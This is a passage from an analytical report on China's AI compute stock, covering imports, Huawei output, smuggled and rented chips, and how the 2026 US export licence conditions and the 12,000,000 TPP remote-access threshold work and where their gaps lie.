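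Huawei's production is the main uncertainty. SemiAnalysis's estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to 1.3 million Ascends, close to ChinaTalk's figure, with 805,000 of them expected in 2025. But McGuire cites a Commerce Department estimate that all of China would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. If Huawei made 400,000 that year, ChinaTalk's total for Chinese chips would be about a quarter too high.

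Huawei's revenue gives a rough check on how many chips it sold. It earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The 2025 revenue comes to $9,300 a chip if Huawei sold 805,000 and $37,500 if it sold 200,000. The lower price is less than Nvidia charged for an H20, which has a fifth of the 910C's compute, and the higher is well above the price of an H100. A price in between seems more plausible, though many of the chips were 910Bs, which should be cheaper, and some of the revenue may come from whole systems.

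All these figures use Huawei's rated speeds, which many customers may not reach.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers don't publish records, so analysts estimate smuggling from criminal cases, press investigations and customs data. Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first counts chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, which Epoch AI estimates at about 80,000 chips.

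Known smuggling cases add up to about 280,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling becomes known, which gave an estimate of 530,000. A second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, and came to 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

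The detection rate for chip smuggling matters more than any single case. Epoch AI puts it anywhere from 10 to 80 percent and says the evidence cannot narrow that range. Its central value comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is a reasonable source but does not measure chip smuggling.

ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, mainly because ChinaTalk assumes fewer of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. The estimate builds on CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 and that these might have provided 1 to 30 percent of the inference compute China acquired that year.

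SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100 equivalents, imply about 900,000 H100 equivalents per gigawatt, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million. That is double Epoch AI's median but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure presumably includes most of 2026.

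Part of the evidence comes from a mismatch in trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

The mismatch alone doesn't prove smuggling, since legal servers can take the same route. The prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average. Eight H20s or eight RTX Pro 5500s cost less than $100,000, so those legal Nvidia chips can't account for the prices. Nanos and his co-authors find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At the value per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100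 equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives nearly 1.3 million, the same as the estimate from power.

The agreement is encouraging, but both conversions are crude, and SemiAnalysis shares much of its data only with paying customers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a smaller discrepancy for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports.

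Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones. Nvidia will not service them, so a cluster could lose more of its capacity to failures.

### Rented capacity abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies remotely use the equivalent of about 1.03 million H100s, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the largest and least certain of its figures. The biggest single unknown is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

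Public evidence leaves wide uncertainty about how much American computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, starts from the 16 million H100 equivalents that American cloud companies hold, subtracts what American AI developers rent, and concludes that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to about 9 million. The upper figure is the most that could be left for them, not an estimate of what they rent.

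The smuggling estimate may also include some rented chips. If Nvidia's inspectors overlooked a chip in a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, Epoch AI counts it as smuggled even though a Chinese customer may be renting it.

Chinese companies seem able to use remote chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in communicating with them. The chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, and Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models in an American cloud. Serving users in China from abroad is harder, because the Chinese government will not let large volumes of their data leave the country. Capacity rented abroad therefore probably adds less to inference for Chinese users than its size suggests, and the November 2026 rule on remote access may reduce that capacity.

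### The total compared with American capacity

The table totals ChinaTalk's figures first in the usual unit and then in units of the H100's memory bandwidth, 3.35 terabytes per second. The bandwidth column uses manufacturers' figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. Other Chinese chips are assumed to have the same ratio of bandwidth to compute as Huawei's, and smuggled and rented chips are assumed to have the H100's ratio, which is close to Blackwell's.

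| Source | H100 equivalents by compute | 90 percent range | H100 equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 450,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 | 4,800,000 |

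The H20s provide only about 8 percent of the total compute but 37 percent of the total memory bandwidth, and nearly half of the bandwidth inside China. Someone who looks only at the compute column would conclude that selling China the H20 made little difference.

Two other estimates are close to ChinaTalk's. Its companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates how much computing power China's AI companies need and also arrives at 2.8 million. Its author, Nick Corvino, admits that both articles could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader of the first article pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

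Published estimates of China's share of world compute differ mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese companies own legally. Epoch AI's later work with customs records gives about 10 percent. Chips from smaller Chinese designers and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips account for nearly all of the difference. ChinaTalk's total is higher, at about 14 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide, because it includes rented chips.

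The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, or roughly 14 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is almost eight times the 1.8 million inside China. Google alone owns about 5 million, more than ChinaTalk's total for China including rented chips. OpenAI had access to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Measured by memory bandwidth, the American lead over chips inside China shrinks to just under four to one, assuming the American stock has about the same ratio of bandwidth to compute as the H100. The figure is approximate because that ratio varies considerably among Google's own chips. Counting rented chips as Chinese capacity lowers the lead to about five to one by compute and three to one by bandwidth.

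The American lead in hardware for inference at scale is probably larger than the bandwidth figures imply. Blackwell's measured speed advantage over the H100 on DeepSeek's models is larger than its bandwidth advantage, and American companies own far more Blackwell chips than Chinese companies do.

These totals describe the end of 2025 or early 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, China would have had to add more than two million H100 equivalents inside its borders by November 2026 to keep its share. Licensed H200s supplied about 100,000, and not all of those were allowed in. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Unless smuggling was much larger than even SemiAnalysis believes, China's share of the world's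 compute has probably fallen since these counts.

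## Setting licence conditions and volume limits

A limit on each chip does not restrict how many chips a country can buy. Two H200s have more memory bandwidth than one B300, so a Chinese company with enough H200s can match the total memory bandwidth of any number of B300s. In 2026 BIS added two limits on quantity. The January rule, which allows case-by-case review of the H200 and similar chips, caps how many of each model an exporter can send to China. The November rule requires a licence for chips in data centres abroad once the computing power those data centres provide to Chinese companies passes a threshold.

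The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the January rule by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but did not explain how sales to China would add to them. It gave clearer reasons for the licence conditions, which are meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's and to keep chip factories available for American orders. The first aim sets a loose standard, since the United States has almost eight times as much AI compute as there is inside China.

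### Putting American customers first

An exporter must first report how many units of the chip it has shipped to American customers, list the chip's specifications, and explain any changes since launch. These disclosures are meant to rule out chips designed for China, like the H20, and BIS can check them against data sheets and sales records. But the regulation does not require that the chip was already on sale in January 2026, so a manufacturer could design a chip for China and sell it cheaply in the United States first to qualify.

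The exporter must then certify that the sale will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) points out that this wording includes gaming cards and server processors. Under a literal reading, an H200 sale would fail if it delayed a delivery of gaming cards to American shops. But the condition does not protect an American company's data centre in Europe, except perhaps one that serves users in the United States.

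IFP suggests that BIS could ask the exporter how many chips it has in stock, how its delivery times have changed over two years, and what prices it offers Chinese and American buyers. Nvidia can answer those questions, but it does not know what TSMC would do with the capacity if the Chinese order disappeared. BIS would have to ask TSMC and the memory makers. The condition can fail because it relies on the exporter to judge what would happen without the sale. BIS also allows for "normal lead times", which makes a delay easier to hide when long waits are already normal.

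### Does an H200 for China cost America a better chip?

The answer differs for chips in stock and chips Nvidia has yet to make. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so few American buyers seemed to want them. Yet the median rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 over 2025.

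IFP finds only weak public evidence that selling this stock would deprive American customers of chips. But it counts a sale as a diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chip at the price offered to China, reportedly about $27,000. Online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000, while some customers could reportedly pay as little as $17,000. Only private contracts could show whether any American customer would have bought at the price offered to China.

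For new production, IFP considers diversion almost certain. The H200 and the B200 use the same eight-layer HBM3E stacks, six in an H200 and eight in a B200. If memory makers cannot produce more of them, 100,000 H200s for China could delay

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000

In IFP's comparison, China would gain 100,000 H200s and the United States would lose 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is faster, IFP calculates that the United States would lose 1.7 times as much 8-bit compute as China would gain. The B200s would have only 1.25 times the memory bandwidth of the H200s.

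IFP describes these trade-offs as maximums because they assume a completely fixed supply of memory. That assumption was close to true in early 2026, when all three HBM makers had sold out their production for the year and Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand.

The calculation also assumes that memory is the scarcest part. If processor dies were scarcer, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s, because a B200 has two large dies and an H200 has one. The United States would then lose slightly more compute than China gained, but less memory bandwidth.

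The last assumption is that all the B200s would have gone to American customers. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If the delayed chips had followed that pattern, America would have lost about 56,000 of them, which together have 1.3 times the compute of China's H200s and slightly less memory bandwidth. The argument is therefore stronger for compute than for memory bandwidth. IFP's best evidence of a direct trade-off is that Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its newer Vera Rubin chips in March 2026, while Beijing was holding up imports. This shows that the two products compete for production capacity, but it doesn't establish how many chips America loses for each H200.

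This argument is strongest for H200s that are never used. Nvidia had made about 250,000 for China by early March, with enough memory for 187,500 B200s. Any of them now in a Hong Kong warehouse used memory that could have gone into chips for American customers, without giving China any computing power.

The supply conditions can be criticised as too strict or too weak, depending on how BIS applies them. If BIS applied them strictly, it would have to refuse nearly every H200 made during the shortage, and perhaps much of the older stock, which would defeat a policy meant to allow sales. If it accepted Nvidia's assurance that no American order was late, the conditions would protect very little. BIS set no method for deciding what counts as a diversion. It wanted discretion, and vague conditions let it approve sales from stock during a glut and refuse new production during a shortage. The approvals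 up to May 2026 don't show which approach it took, because they included at most 579,000 Nvidia chips, which the company's existing stock could have covered.

### The 50 percent cap

An exporter's shipments of a chip model to China may not exceed half of its shipments of that model for use in the United States since launch. BIS states this cap in units of product in its introduction to the rule and in aggregate TPP (the combined TPP of all the chips) in the regulation. For a single model, both give the same limit, as would a cap in aggregate memory bandwidth. The choice of unit matters only when a cap adds up different models.

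IFP estimates that the cap allows about 787,500 H200s. IFP starts from Epoch AI's count of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025 and assumes that about half were H200s and that 75 percent of those went to American sites. Higher American sales could raise the limit to about a million. By ChinaTalk's count of chips in China, 787,500 H200s would add about 43 percent to the country's compute and 30 percent to its memory bandwidth.

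BIS can check the cap against sales records, which is much easier than checking for diversion. But each model has its own cap, so the total grows with the number of models that qualify. The H100 is below both January limits, and on IFP's assumptions its cap would allow roughly another 800,000 chips. The cap would allow the government to approve other models, though the tariff on the H200 and MI325X suggests that it does not intend to.

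Smuggling can also raise the legal limit. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest route by which restricted chips reach China. If Nvidia recorded those chips as sales for American use, every two smuggled out would allow one more legal export. Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, and the chips there would probably count as sales for American use too.

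AMD's approvals are hard to reconcile with the cap. The licensing records list 300,000 AMD chips, but IFP puts the limit for the MI325X at about 29,600. To export 300,000 of them, AMD would need American sales of 600,000, more than seven times the 79,200 it is estimated to have sold worldwide by late 2025. The approvals may be for older models that sold better. BIS may also have approved more than the cap allows and left it to AMD to stop exporting at the limit.

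### Screening buyers and testing chips

The next conditions are meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese armed forces, intelligence services and weapons programmes. The exporter confirms that none of them will own the chips or use them remotely. It also passes on the buyer's description of its physical security and customer screening. BIS can compare names with its lists, but otherwise depends heavily on what the buyer tells the exporter. The legal definition of a military user also differs from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and companies on that list were due to receive over 30 percent of the approved chips.

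Unless BIS agrees, buyers that rent out computing power are also barred from transferring the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s. The restriction might not apply if Alibaba used the H200s only to generate rollouts and updated the weights on other chips, but an outsider could hardly tell which it had done.

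The exporter must also list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, so that officials can check for banned organisations. For a Chinese cloud company, the list would include nearly all its customers. Those customers may change every day, but the exporter has to list only the ones the company expects at the time of the application and does not have to update the list. A banned organisation could also rent the chips through a front company.

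The independent laboratory that tests each shipment chooses its own samples and must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time. Sampling should catch a whole batch of the wrong chips but can easily miss a few. If 1 percent of the chips in a large shipment were more powerful, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 60 percent of the time. Performance testing also cannot establish where a chip will end up.

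These conditions apply only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for re-exports from other countries and for Chinese companies' own sites abroad. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia, but until November it could rent them in Malaysia. BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

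### Twelve million TPP

Under the November rule, a data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies from China and other D:5 countries if it gives them more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Linked data centres count as one. An exporter needs a licence only if it knows that its chips will go into such a data centre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used aggregate TPP before, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), that rule would have let a single buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without an individual licence. BIS also planned TPP allocations for whole countries, which would have limited each country's total as well as the size of each site.

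The November threshold adds up different chips, so the unit matters. The table shows how many chips of a single kind fit within the threshold. The last two columns cover only decode. They use the roofline estimates for eight-chip servers running a dense 70-billion-parameter model and extend that calculation to the B300.

| Chip | Number within 12,000,000 TPP | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Output with 4,000-token contexts (million tokens/s) | Output with 128,000-token contexts (thousand tokens/s) |
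|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 200–222 | 1,600–1,800 | 1.0–1.1 | 36–40 |
| Nvidia H100 | 757 | 2,500 | 1.6 | 52 |
| Nvidia H200 | 757 | 3,600 | 2.2 | 79 |
| Nvidia H20 | 5,067 | 20,300 | 6.3 | 430 |

The 758th H200 would exceed the threshold. A site with the same TPP in H20s would have 5.6 times the memory bandwidth and could produce about three to five times as much text. B300s with the same TPP would produce about half as much as the H200s, because their TPP includes 4-bit arithmetic that this model does not use. The H20s' advantage is smaller with DeepSeek's models. At the measured speeds, they would decode 1.6 to 2.4 times as much text as the H100s or H800s that fit within the threshold. An operator that wants to serve as many Chinese users as possible without a licence therefore has a reason to choose older chips.

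The rule does not, however, cover H20s or servers whose only AI chips are H20s. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers chips in ECCN 3A090, computers in the matching entry 4A090, and some related items. An operator in Malaysia could therefore install 50,000 H20s for Chinese customers without a licence under this rule, although Nvidia's private letter of April 2025 may still restrict some of those sales. The RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia can still supply, is outside the rule for the same reason.

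H20s could still affect whether a site that also has listed chips needs a licence. If BIS counts H20s towards the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, a site that rents 5,068 of them to Chinese companies would need a licence for its first H200. If BIS counts only listed chips, the same site could add 757 H200s without a licence.

TPP suits the threshold's stated purpose, which is to hinder Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 have a combined TPP of 32.4 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. With 757 H200s, the same run would take about five months instead of under two. That delay would be a serious obstacle for a developer of larger models, but 757 H200s can serve a great many users.

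BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it considers them less of a threat. This exemption makes capacity harder to count because the same chips can later run language models, and BIS would need the operator's records to detect the switch.

### Counting bandwidth or tokens instead

If BIS replaced the threshold with 3,600 terabytes per second of total memory bandwidth, the limit for H200s would hardly change, at 750. But a site could have 450 B300s, with more than twice the TPP that the current rule allows, so the change would weaken the limit on training. Requiring a licence for any site that exceeded either the current threshold or the bandwidth limit would avoid this. It would keep the limit for B300s at 200 to 222 and reduce the limit for H20s from 5,067 to 900.

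Changing the unit would leave the largest gap open unless BIS also extended the rule to chips outside 3A090, such as the H20. It could do so by including any data centre chip above a certain memory bandwidth.

A cap on measured output would limit inference most directly. Operators already count tokens to bill their customers, so BIS could ask for those records. But a small model needs far less computation per token than a large one, so a cap in tokens would push operators towards larger models. A cap on how fast the hardware could run a standard model would avoid this, but better software, like AMD's for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could put a site over the limit without any new chips. Software doesn't change a chip's TPP, so a cap in TPP would give operators the same certainty that it gives chip designers.

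### Splitting capacity

An operator can stay below the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers over several sites. Ten separate sites with 757 H200s each would provide ten times the limit. BIS tried to prevent this by counting linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

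This definition works better against training than against inference. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so the sites would clearly be linked. For inference, each site can hold its own copy of the model and answer its own users. A customer could rent from five unrelated companies and distribute the requests itself, so the sites would need no link to each other. Rollouts for reinforcement learning are almost as easy to separate.

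Operators may also try to divide capacity within a site. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, so that only the Chinese customers' share counts. BIS could check contracts and network settings, but a cloud company can reassign a server in minutes. The rule still applies when an operator later moves chips to Chinese customers, so operators cannot avoid it by starting with other tenants.

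The threshold's effect also depends on whether BIS adds up the computing power a site provides to all its Chinese customers. If the threshold applied to each company separately, one building could provide 757 H200s to each of ten Chinese companies. Wiley's description of computing power provided to "an entity" would permit that reading, but BIS refers to companies in the plural, which suggests a combined total.

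For now, Nvidia sellers are stricter than the rule. They have refused to supply specialised AI cloud companies that give any capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). While this lasts, those companies cannot both get new Nvidia chips and keep Chinese tenants, even below 12,000,000 TPP, so the exact threshold matters mainly to operators that already have their chips.
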